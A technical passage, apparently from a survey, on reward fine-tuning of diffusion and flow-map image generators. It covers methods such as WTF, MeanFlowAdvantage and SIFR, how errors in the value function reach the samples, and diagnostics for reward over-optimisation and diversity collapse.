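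Flow maps behave better than that critic, at least in theory. Shen and colleagues show that in an idealised form of training, where updates change the learned function directly and continuously, the learned jump is always a composition of the true flow and the initial network's jump. For the type of self-distillation that WTF uses, the learned jump follows the true flow from $s$ to a hand-off time, then makes the initial network's jump to $t$. If the velocity is already exact and stays fixed, the initial network's share of the interval shrinks as $e^{-\ell}$ with training time $\ell$, to about 5% at $\ell = 3$.

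In WTF, the velocity changes during training. The velocity and the jumps share the same weights, and each is used to compute the other's target. The convergence results don't cover this coupled system, so whether it converges has to be tested experimentally.

### Results on images

Mammadov and colleagues fine-tuned a text-to-image flow map on HPSv2 and sampled from it with different numbers of evaluations. They measured diversity as the average squared DreamSim distance between images made from the same prompt. DreamSim distance is a learned measure of how different two images look.

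| Evaluations | HPSv2, base | HPSv2, WTF | Diversity, base | Diversity, WTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.228 | 0.347 | 0.548 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.255 | 0.401 | 0.426 | 0.250 |
| 8 | 0.264 | 0.400 | 0.361 | 0.233 |
| 50 | 0.274 | 0.398 | 0.281 | 0.217 |

The fine-tuned model scored as well with four evaluations as with fifty, which suggests that its jumps stayed consistent with its velocity. Diversity fell by 41% at four evaluations and by 23% at fifty. Some of that loss may be harmless, since the base model's diversity also falls as its images improve with more steps. ImageReward, which wasn't used in training, rose from 0.67 to 1.38 at four evaluations, so the gain isn't confined to the training reward.

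At 50 evaluations, Adjoint Matching reached an HPSv2 score of 0.357 with a diversity of 0.210, so WTF did better on both. Flow-GRPO reached only 0.303 but kept more diversity, at 0.250. WTF matched Adjoint Matching's best score with 47 times less computation, and Flow-GRPO's best score with 280 times less. All three methods started from the same flow map, and the comparison leaves out the computation needed to distill it, which a developer with an ordinary flow model would have to do first. The methods also used different learning rates, from $2\times10^{-5}$ for Adjoint Matching to $10^{-3}$ for WTF. The ratios therefore compare complete training recipes, and it is unknown how much of the reduction in computation comes from short rollouts.

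On ImageNet, WTF raised the one-step HPSv2 score from 0.214 to 0.319, while diversity fell from 0.790 to 0.482. Variational Flow Maps was a close competitor. It trains a flow map together with an adapter that chooses the starting noise, and it produces only a one-step sampler. It had the same diversity as WTF and a slightly lower HPSv2 score (0.307), but scored higher on ImageReward (0.860 against 0.612) and on PickScore, another preference model. Neither ImageReward nor PickScore was a training reward, so WTF's advantage over this method may be specific to HPSv2.

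### The simplified gradient in the large runs

The fixed-point theorem doesn't apply to these image models, because the large runs use a simplified value gradient. The reward term in the exact gradient is $\lambda\,\nabla X_{t,1}(x_t)^\top\nabla r(x_1)$, which carries the reward gradient back from the finished sample to the state $x_t$. The simplified version omits the derivative of the jump and uses $\lambda\nabla r(x_1)$ at every state. The large runs also rescale the reward gradient to match the size of the base velocity, so their $\lambda$ is not the $\lambda$ of the control problem. The text-to-image runs also use a different regulariser.

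For Gaussian data with $r(x)=x$ and $\lambda=1$, the simplified version's control would settle at a constant velocity of 1. This velocity does not depend on the data.

| Standard deviation of the data | Optimal shift | Simplified shift | Best objective | Simplified objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| 1 | 1.57 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 3.1 | 7.9 | 2.6 |

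The objective is reward minus penalty, and the base model scores 0. The simplified version moves samples twice as far as it should in directions where the data hardly vary, and there it ends up worse than no fine-tuning. It moves them only a fifth as far in directions where the data vary a lot. Its velocity correction is therefore not the value gradient of the stated problem, so nobody can recover that value function from its weights.

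In practice the simplified version did better. After 800 text-to-image updates, it reached an HPSv2 score of 0.395 with a diversity of 0.195, against 0.377 and 0.163 for the exact gradient. A comparison over three seeds gave a similar result. Mammadov and colleagues don't establish why. An imperfect flow map may have unreliable derivatives even where its endpoints are good, or the velocity penalty may poorly describe what makes images good and varied. Either way, the strong image results are evidence for the training recipe, but much weaker evidence about the optimal value function, because the version that approximates it more closely did worse.

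### Reweighting samples by their advantage

WTF needs a reward it can differentiate. A yes-or-no judgement, such as whether an image contains the right words, gives no gradient. Tang, Xie and Lin (2026), in *MeanFlowAdvantage*, train a flow map from reward scores alone. The current sampler makes a group of images for each prompt, and each image gets an advantage $A$ between $-1$ and 1 that measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. The method then noises each finished image $x_1$ back to a state $x_s$ and trains the jump from there with the loss

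$$A\,\|v_{s,t}-y\|^2 + \gamma\,\|v_{s,t}-v^{\text{old}}_{s,t}\|^2 + \kappa\,\|v_{s,t}-v^{\text{base}}_{s,t}\|^2 ,$$

up to a factor that depends only on time. The target $y$ is the MeanFlow target for that image, the straight-line velocity plus a correction for the length of the jump. The correction comes from the frozen old sampler. The other two terms hold the jump near the old sampler and, much more weakly, near the base model.

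An image with a negative advantage pushes the jump away from its target. With $\gamma=1.1$ and $\kappa=0.001$, the coefficients still add up to at least 0.101, so the loss always has a minimum. If the old and base velocities are 0 and the target is 1, an image with $A=1$ puts the minimum at 0.48, and one with $A=-1$ puts it at $-9.9$. The initial gradients are equally large, but the second minimum is much farther away because the coefficients add up to only 0.101, compared with 2.101 for the first image.

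Averaged over many images, and with $\kappa=0$, the loss amounts to ordinary flow-map training on a reweighted distribution,

$$q(x)\;\propto\;(\gamma + A(x))\,p^{\text{old}}(x).$$

An image with $A=1$ counts 21 times as much as one with $A=-1$. If half the images are good ($A=1$) and half are bad ($A=-1$), good images make up 95% of $q$.

Tang and colleagues then prove when a sampler inherits this improvement. If the trained jumps satisfy the MeanFlow equation for $q$ at every pair of times, using their own derivatives in the correction, they are the exact flow map to $q$. The sampler then draws from $q$ with any number of steps, on any grid of times. The average reward rises by

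$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,r)}{\gamma+\mathbb{E}[A]},$$

which is never negative if $A$ increases with a single reward $r$. The theorem assumes $\kappa=0$, an exact derivative in the correction, $\gamma+A>0$ for every sample, and unrestricted smooth functions in place of a network. The old sampler must also already be an exact flow map for its own outputs. Like the theorem for WTF, it describes a fixed point and doesn't show that training gets there.

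The method never estimates how good an intermediate state is, but a value function is present all the same. For jumps of zero length, the exact solution changes the old velocity by

$$\frac{1-s}{s}\,\nabla\log\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma+A(X_1)\mid X_s=x\big].$$

This is the velocity correction for the memoryless KL problem, with $e^{\lambda r}$ replaced by $\gamma+A$. Regression on reweighted images therefore also produces the gradient of a soft value function. This value function applies to only one round of training, because the old sampler and the advantages change after each round. With $\kappa=0$, nothing keeps later rounds close to the original base model, so the final sampler need not match the reward-tilted distribution for any $\lambda$.

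In image tests with four evaluations, MeanFlowAdvantage scored 0.330 on HPSv2, up from 0.297 for its starting model. MeanFlowNFT, which moves the jumps in the same direction but with a different step size, scored 0.327. MeanFlowAdvantage also beat MeanFlowNFT on the seven other measures, mostly by small margins. On a task of designing promoters, the stretches of DNA that help switch genes on, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable when they learned from their own samples.

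An ablation supports the theorem's requirement that its condition hold for every pair of times. Normally half of the training examples use zero-length jumps and the rest use longer ones. When Tang and colleagues trained on zero-length jumps only, the run collapsed after about 670 updates, and its combined score on held-out prompts ended at 2.96 instead of 8.98. This training still applied the reward signal to the velocity, but not to the jumps that generated the next round of images.

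### Sampling with more steps than in training

An exact flow map gives the same image with four steps as with 32, so fine-tuning at four steps should raise the reward at every step count, and adding steps afterwards should have no effect. Extra steps help only when the long jumps are worse than the short ones.

MeanFlowAdvantage comes close to this pattern in its scores. The model trained on four-step samples reached HPSv2 scores of 0.248 with one step, 0.316 with two, 0.330 with four and 0.332 with 32. But Tang and colleagues also measured the distance between the image produced by one direct jump and the image produced by several shorter jumps from the same noise. Relative to the size of the image vectors, the distance was 0.40 for two jumps and 0.76 for 32. The one-step images are the weakest, so this comparison exaggerates the inconsistency at four steps or more, but it still shows that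 the trained map is some way from the fixed point in the theorem.

In a broader test, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned one four-step model with seven methods and sampled each result with 4, 8, 16 and 32 steps, using the same 256 prompts and no further training. None of the training rewards improved systematically with more steps. From 4 to 32 steps, the score from HPSv3, a newer preference model that none of the methods trained on, changed by between $+1.0\%$ and $-6.8\%$ for six of the seven methods, and fell by 17% for the model before fine-tuning. The jumps were therefore already inconsistent before reward fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned models seem to have kept a milder form of this inconsistency. Each method was trained only once, so the differences between methods mean little.

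Individual images changed more than the averages. Some looked cleaner with 8 or 16 steps than with 4. On two prompts that asked for written text, images from two of the fine-tuned models contained little more than the lettering with 32 steps, and their HPSv3 scores fell from about 12 to 0.3. CLIPScore, one of the training rewards, rose for both images.

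## How value errors reach the samples, and how to check for them

Every sampler described so far uses an approximate value function, whether it comes from a critic, a look-ahead network or the fine-tuned weights. Under the KL penalty, an exact formula gives how much an error in the value gradient lowers the objective. It also gives an upper bound on how far the finished samples can be from their target.

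### From the control to the samples

Suppose a diffusion uses some control $u$, while the optimal control is $u^*_t = \sigma_t\nabla V_t$. Itô's formula gives the change in the optimal value along the path that $u$ produces:

$$dV_t(X_t) = \Big(\partial_t V + a_t\cdot\nabla V + \tfrac12\sigma_t^2\Delta V + \sigma_t u_t\cdot\nabla V\Big)dt + \sigma_t\nabla V\cdot dB_t .$$

By the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the first three terms add up to $-\tfrac12\|u^*_t\|^2$. The fourth is $u_t\cdot u^*_t$. Integrating from noise to data and averaging removes the Brownian term, and $V_1=\lambda r$, so

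$$\mathbb{E}[\lambda r(X_1)] - \mathbb{E}[V_0(X_0)] = \mathbb{E}\int_0^1\Big(u_t\cdot u^*_t - \tfrac12\|u^*_t\|^2\Big)dt .$$

Write $J(u)$ for the expected scaled reward minus the control cost. Subtracting that cost from both sides completes a square:

$$\mathbb{E}[V_0(X_0)] - J(u) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\|u_t-u^*_t\|^2\,dt .$$

The left side is the shortfall from the best sampler with the same starting noise. By Girsanov's theorem, the right side is the KL divergence of the sampler's paths from the optimal paths. *An optimal control perspective on diffusion-based generative modeling* (2022) states this result for general controls. The performance-difference identity plays the same role for deterministic flows. As in the earlier identity for denoising chains, the divergence between paths is an upper bound on the divergence between finished samples.

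In the running Gaussian example, with $r(x)=x$, $\lambda=1$ and the memoryless schedule, a value gradient that is too steep by a fraction $\delta$ lowers the KL-regularized reward by $\delta^2/2$ from its optimum. A 20% error lowers it by 0.02 and moves the output mean from 1 to 1.2. Using no control is a 100% error and lowers it by 0.5.

The identity compares samplers with the same starting noise, so it leaves out the bias that a schedule with memory causes. That bias adds $\log Z - \mathbb{E}[V_0(X_0)]$ to the path divergence from the fully tilted process. With a correlation of 0.8 between start and end, the extra term is 0.32, even if the value gradient is exact.

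### Small value errors with large slopes

For a sampler that follows an estimate $\hat V$, the shortfall is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\sigma_t^2\,\|\nabla\hat V_t-\nabla V_t\|^2\,dt .$$

An error in the value estimate affects steering only if it differs between states at the same time and prompt, so an estimate that is 10 too high at every state still steers perfectly. The noise level determines how much these differences matter. Under the memoryless schedule, the same error in the estimate's slope is weighted 81 times as heavily at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$.

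But critics are usually trained on values, and a good fit to the values doesn't ensure a good fit to their slopes. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) studies a case where the values fit well but the slopes don't. In classifier guidance, a network takes a noisy sample and predicts the probability that the finished sample will have some label, and the sampler follows the gradient of the log-probability. This log-probability is a soft value function, with the label's probability in place of $e^{\lambda r}$.

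They took a known classifier on 50-dimensional Gaussian data and multiplied its predicted probability by $1+\delta_n\sin(nx_1)$, a small ripple, over part of the space. The ripple's slope is about $n\delta_n$, which can stay large as the ripple's height, $\delta_n$, shrinks.

| Ripple height $\delta_n$ | KL error of the classifier, $n=10$ to $n=1000$ | Mean squared gradient error, $n=10$ to $n=1000$ |
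|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | $2\times10^{-3}$ to $2\times10^{-7}$ | 0.343 throughout |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | $2\times10^{-2}$ to $2\times10^{-3}$ | about 4 to about 300 |

The path divergence may overstate how much such ripples affect the samples. In exact continuous time, a path crosses many ripples and their pushes largely cancel, so the final samples can be nearly right. A sampler with finite steps doesn't get this cancellation, because it evaluates the slope at one point and then takes a step much longer than the ripple's width.

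If the error in $\hat V$ is smooth, a bound on its size also bounds its slope. Suppose the error is at most $e$ in magnitude everywhere, its slope at some point is $g$, and its curvature is at most $\beta$. Moving a distance $\eta$ from that point in the steepest direction changes the error by at least $g\eta-\tfrac12\beta\eta^2$, and the change can't exceed $2e$. Hence $g\le 2e/\eta+\tfrac12\beta\eta$, and minimizing over $\eta$ gives $g\le2\sqrt{\beta e}$. With $\beta=1$, a value error of 0.01 still allows a slope error of 0.2. Guo and colleagues use this argument for the predicted endpoint in VaRL.

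Sahu and colleagues prove a similar bound for average errors. If the classifier is as smooth as the true one and its KL error is $\varepsilon^2$, the mean squared gradient error is at most of order $d\varepsilon$ in $d$ dimensions, up to logarithmic factors. They show that the dependence on $\varepsilon$ can't be improved, and note that some of their smoothness conditions may fail for typical deep networks.

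A training method can also control the error in the gradient directly. Mou (2025), in *Is RL fine-tuning harder than regression?*, fits $e^{V}$ by solving the linear Kolmogorov equation within a chosen class of functions. The combined error in the fitted function and its gradient is guaranteed to be comparable to the smallest the class allows, plus a statistical term for finite data. But the theorem requires a noise level bounded above and away from zero, which excludes deterministic flows and the memoryless schedule. It also requires the class of functions to be convex, which excludes neural networks.

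Mou also measures value errors on states from the base model, while the shortfall formula averages them over the fine-tuned sampler's paths. If the reward lies between 0 and $R$, the optimal sampler visits some states up to $e^{\lambda R}$ times as often as the base model, or about 148 times when $\lambda R=5$. If a critic is trained only on base samples, its training data may therefore include very few of the states it has to steer the sampler through.

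### What fewer steps buy

In a chain with $K$ random steps, a sampler can use the values themselves instead of their slopes. Suppose each estimate $\hat V_k$ at an intermediate state is within $e$ of the truth, the final reward is exact, and the sampler tilts each transition exactly, so that $\hat q(x'\mid x)\propto p(x'\mid x)\,e^{\hat V_{k+1}(x')}$. Write $D=\hat V_{k+1}-V_{k+1}$ for the error at the next state. Then $\hat q$ is proportional to $q^*e^{D}$, and the divergence of one step is

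$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat q\,\|\,q^*) = \log\mathbb{E}_{\hat q}\Big[e^{-(D-\mathbb{E}_{\hat q}[D])}\Big].$$

Hoeffding's lemma bounds the right side by one eighth of the squared width of the interval that contains $D$. The width here is $2e$, so each step contributes at most $e^2/2$. The last step uses the true reward and contributes nothing. By the chain rule for KL divergence, the steps add up to

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat q(\text{path})\,\|\,q^*(\text{path})\big)\le\frac{(K-1)\,e^2}{2}.$$

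With $e=0.2$, the bound is 0.06 for four steps and 0.98 for fifty. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any kind of output is then off by at most 0.17 with the four-step sampler and at most 0.70 with the fifty-step sampler.

Using fewer steps therefore reduces the effect of value errors on the samples, but only if the errors are rough, meaning that they differ a lot between the possible next states of a single step. A smooth error is nearly the same for all the possible next states of a short step, so it mostly cancels in the normalisation. Each short step then contributes about $\tfrac12\sigma_k^2\|\nabla D\|^2$, and the sum over steps approaches the continuous-time formula instead of growing with $K$.

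Large steps can break the assumption of exact tilting, because the optimal transition may lie outside the family of distributions that the sampler can represent. In the earlier two-peaked example with $s=1$, the best shifted Gaussian lost 0.62 in one step even with perfect values, ten times the four-step bound above. Large steps also make a sampler that follows the value gradient less accurate, because it holds the drift fixed while the state moves. Potaptchik and colleagues include this as a separate error in their bound on the drift, and it shrinks as the number of steps grows. A developer who cuts the number of steps should therefore focus on improving the transitions, for example by drawing several candidates per step and selecting among them by value.

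### Checks a developer can run

No single test covers all of these errors. The table lists five that need only samples, rewards and the two models.

| Check | Expected result | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Average of $e^{\hat V}$ at the next state, divided by $e^{\hat V}$ now, under the base model | 1 at every state | Ratios that differ between states at the same time |
| Predicted value against realised reward | Agreement that tightens towards $t=1$ | Large errors that persist into the last steps |
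| Reward at several step counts | Roughly level | A reward that appears only at the step count used in training |
| Rewards not used in training | Rise, then level off | A fall while the training reward keeps rising |
| Diversity per prompt, at equal reward | Some loss | Nearly the same image from every noise vector |

The averaging check is the soft Bellman equation. In the earlier example, where the base model moves to A or B and finishes well 20% or 60% of the time, a critic that has learned the expected scaled reward predicts 0.28 at A and 0.83 at B. Its ratio is 1.21 at A and 1.22 at B. Ratios above 1 are typical of a critic that leaves out the Jensen gap. Because the two ratios are almost equal, the error is nearly constant, and the critic's predictions for A and B differ by 0.555, close to the true difference of 0.560. Sampling with this critic would choose between A and B almost perfectly,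 which is why the spread of the ratios at one time matters more than their level.

This check needs many draws when high rewards are rare. It also misses ripples in the critic's values that are narrower than one step's noise, because they average out. A developer can catch these ripples by comparing the critic's derivative with the slope of its values over about that distance.

The right comparison for the second check depends on what the critic is supposed to predict. The exact soft value at A is 0.47, while the average scaled reward from A is 0.28 under the base model and 0.69 under the optimal sampler. An exact value function would therefore look wrong if compared directly with either average. Subtracting the later log-ratios $\log(q/p)$ from the scaled reward removes the discrepancy. If the critic predicts expected reward instead, explained variance is a suitable summary.

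Value errors at early sampling steps partly reflect noise that the sampler has yet to draw, so errors at late steps are more informative. *PIRF* (2025) measured value errors for a model of Darcy flow, the seepage of fluid through porous material, using 800 samples and 20 steps. It took the reward at a one-step guess of the finished sample as the predicted value. This prediction was still far from the realised reward in the late steps, probably because a physical equation is sensitive to fine detail that the last steps fill in.

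Comparing rewards at different step counts tests whether a flow map's jumps agree with its velocity. If the reward falls as steps are added, the long jumps have gained reward that the velocity lacks. If it rises, the long jumps have gained less than the velocity has. Average rewards can hide both problems, as they did in FewStepRL, so the developer should also compare individual images made from the same noise.

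The last two checks are for over-optimisation. Kang and colleagues divide it into semantic collapse, where images stop showing recognisable content that fits the prompt, and diversity collapse. In their experiments with aesthetic ratings as the reward, ReFL and DRaFT reached high scores, but alignment with the prompt and diversity fell sharply. DDPO lost diversity quickly without reaching a comparable score, so a low reward does not show that a model has kept its diversity.

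Preference models can't replace a diversity measure, because they score each image in isolation. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* points out that they would not detect a generator that makes nearly the same image every time. Its experiments use 64 images per prompt. They compare methods at the first checkpoint that reaches a given reward, because otherwise the method that has trained least will look the most diverse.

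### Exact values for the wrong reward

A sampler can pass the averaging check at every state and still produce bad samples, because the check takes the reward as given. Suppose all base samples deserve the same score, but one in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 2 points higher. These samples make up 0.07% of the reward-tilted distribution at $\lambda=1$ and 69% at $\lambda=5$. The tilted distribution is the correct solution to the stated problem, so a more accurate value function would only bring the sampler closer to it.

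Poor value estimates can hide a flaw in the reward, because a sampler guided by them may never reach the samples that exploit it. If the images get worse after a developer improves the critic, the reward is the first thing to examine. A held-out reward helps detect such flaws only to the extent that its errors differ from those of the training reward, and preference models trained on similar human ratings may share the same errors.

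### Collapse over repeated rounds

A large $\lambda$ reduces diversity even if the reward is perfect. In the earlier example with the reward $-(x-a)^2$, raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 cuts the variance of the tilted distribution from 0.33 to 0.05.

Repeated rounds of mild fine-tuning can have the same effect. *SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in which each round reweights the current model's samples by a positive reward $r$ and fits the model to the result. After $k$ exact rounds, the distribution is proportional to $r(x)^k\,p(x)$. If one sample has twice the reward of another, ten rounds multiply its relative odds by 1,024. Similarly, ten rounds at $\lambda=1$, each starting from the previous model, are equivalent to one round at $\lambda=10$.

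The compounding stops if every round also keeps a penalty towards the original base model. Mou describes an update with one KL penalty towards the base and another towards the previous model. Give these penalties weights 1 and $w$, and let $c_k$ be the effective reward scale after round $k$. The exact update is

$$c_{k+1}=\frac{\lambda+w\,c_k}{1+w},$$

which approaches $\lambda$ and never passes it. With $\lambda=1$ and $w=9$, the scale is 0.65 after ten rounds. A penalty towards the previous model alone limits the speed of the change but not the distance.

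In practice, the results depend on more than this algebra. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the preference score PickScore, and training that used only above-average samples collapsed with or without a penalty on velocity changes. Their method, SIFR, trained stably. It gives below-average samples negative weights and adjusts the penalty to keep each round's change within a fixed budget. On a 64-billion-parameter model, SIFR was still improving after 2,000 rounds, while two competing methods had levelled off.

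RAM, one of the competing methods, collapsed on the image model FLUX.2 Klein some time after round 300. Its loss includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model, but the penalty may have been too weak, because RAM multiplies it by 1 and the reward signal by 100 or 1,000.

Exact tilting doesn't explain why SIFR was stable. SIFR's penalty is relative to a moving average of recent models, and at the optimum of a round it too multiplies the density by a weight that favours better samples, so its rounds should compound as well. Small steps and the signal from bad samples may postpone the collapse rather than prevent it. Liao and colleagues report encouraging scores after training on three rewards together. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, ImageReward, which they held out, rose from 1.02 to 1.67, and HPSv3 rose from 9.18 to 12.12. But these scores also rate one image at a time, so they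 don't show how much variety survived.

Approximation errors accumulate over rounds too. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) considers a set of responses to a prompt that an exact update would never make rarer. If the actual update in round $s$ misses the exact one by a KL divergence of $\kappa_s$, the set's probability $P_t$ after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\sqrt{P_t}\;\ge\;\sqrt{P_0}-\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\sqrt{\kappa_s}.$$

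For a set that starts with 4% of the probability, ten rounds with an error of 0.0004 each reduce this guarantee to zero. The set may still keep some probability, but the theory no longer ensures it. Rare kinds of output are most at risk, and losing them would barely change the average reward.

### Penalising the outputs themselves

A penalty on paths can also differ from a penalty on outputs, even with exact values. For example, adding a steady rotation that totals a quarter turn to the flow for two-dimensional standard Gaussian data leaves the output distribution unchanged, because a standard Gaussian is rotationally symmetric. But the penalty on the added velocity is 1.64, about twice the penalty for the optimal control that moves the mean in the linear-reward example. Under the memoryless KL penalty, the path and output penalties agree at the optimum but can differ for any sampler still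 in training. Many methods also drop the time weighting that relates squared velocity to KL divergence.

*Distribution-Based Regularization* keeps the velocity penalty and adds a term that depends on the outputs, in a method called DFR. It turns a measure of distance between distributions into an extra reward for each sample. One version uses

$$r_{\text{extra}}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim q}\|x-x'\|^b-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\|x-y\|^b,\qquad 0<b<2,$$

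where $q$ is the current model's distribution and $p$ the base model's. The first average rewards a sample for lying far from the model's other samples, which works against collapse. The second penalises it for lying far from the base model's samples, which limits drift. Another version rewards only dissimilarity from the other samples, as DreamSim measures it.

The experiments added these rewards to RAM on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with three seeds per setting. At a GenEval score of 0.96, the DFR versions had diversities of 0.193 to 0.225, compared with 0.174 for the only RAM setting that reached that score. Their Fréchet distance from the base model's images was 111 to 114, compared with 120 for RAM. On text rendering, DFR reduced this distance by up to 12%. The extra rewards made each training step take 3–9% longer.

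This is good evidence that tuning the KL weight alone doesn't give the best trade-off, since stronger KL penalties kept RAM from reaching the target score. The base model's diversity on the same prompts was 0.302, so the most diverse version recovered only about 40% of the diversity RAM had lost.

The extra reward also changes what a value function would have to predict. The optimum is still a reward-tilted distribution, but its reward depends on the optimum itself:

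$$q^*(x)\;\propto\;p(x)\,\exp\!\big(\lambda\,r(x)+\mu\,r_{\text{extra}}(x;q^*)\big),$$

where $\mu$ sets the strength of the new term. A soft value function exists for this combined reward, but averaging over the base model's runs can't give it in advance, because nobody knows $q^*$ until training has found it. A critic would have to follow a reward that changes with the sampler. DFR avoids this by treating the extra reward as one more number attached to each finished image, and it trains without a critic.
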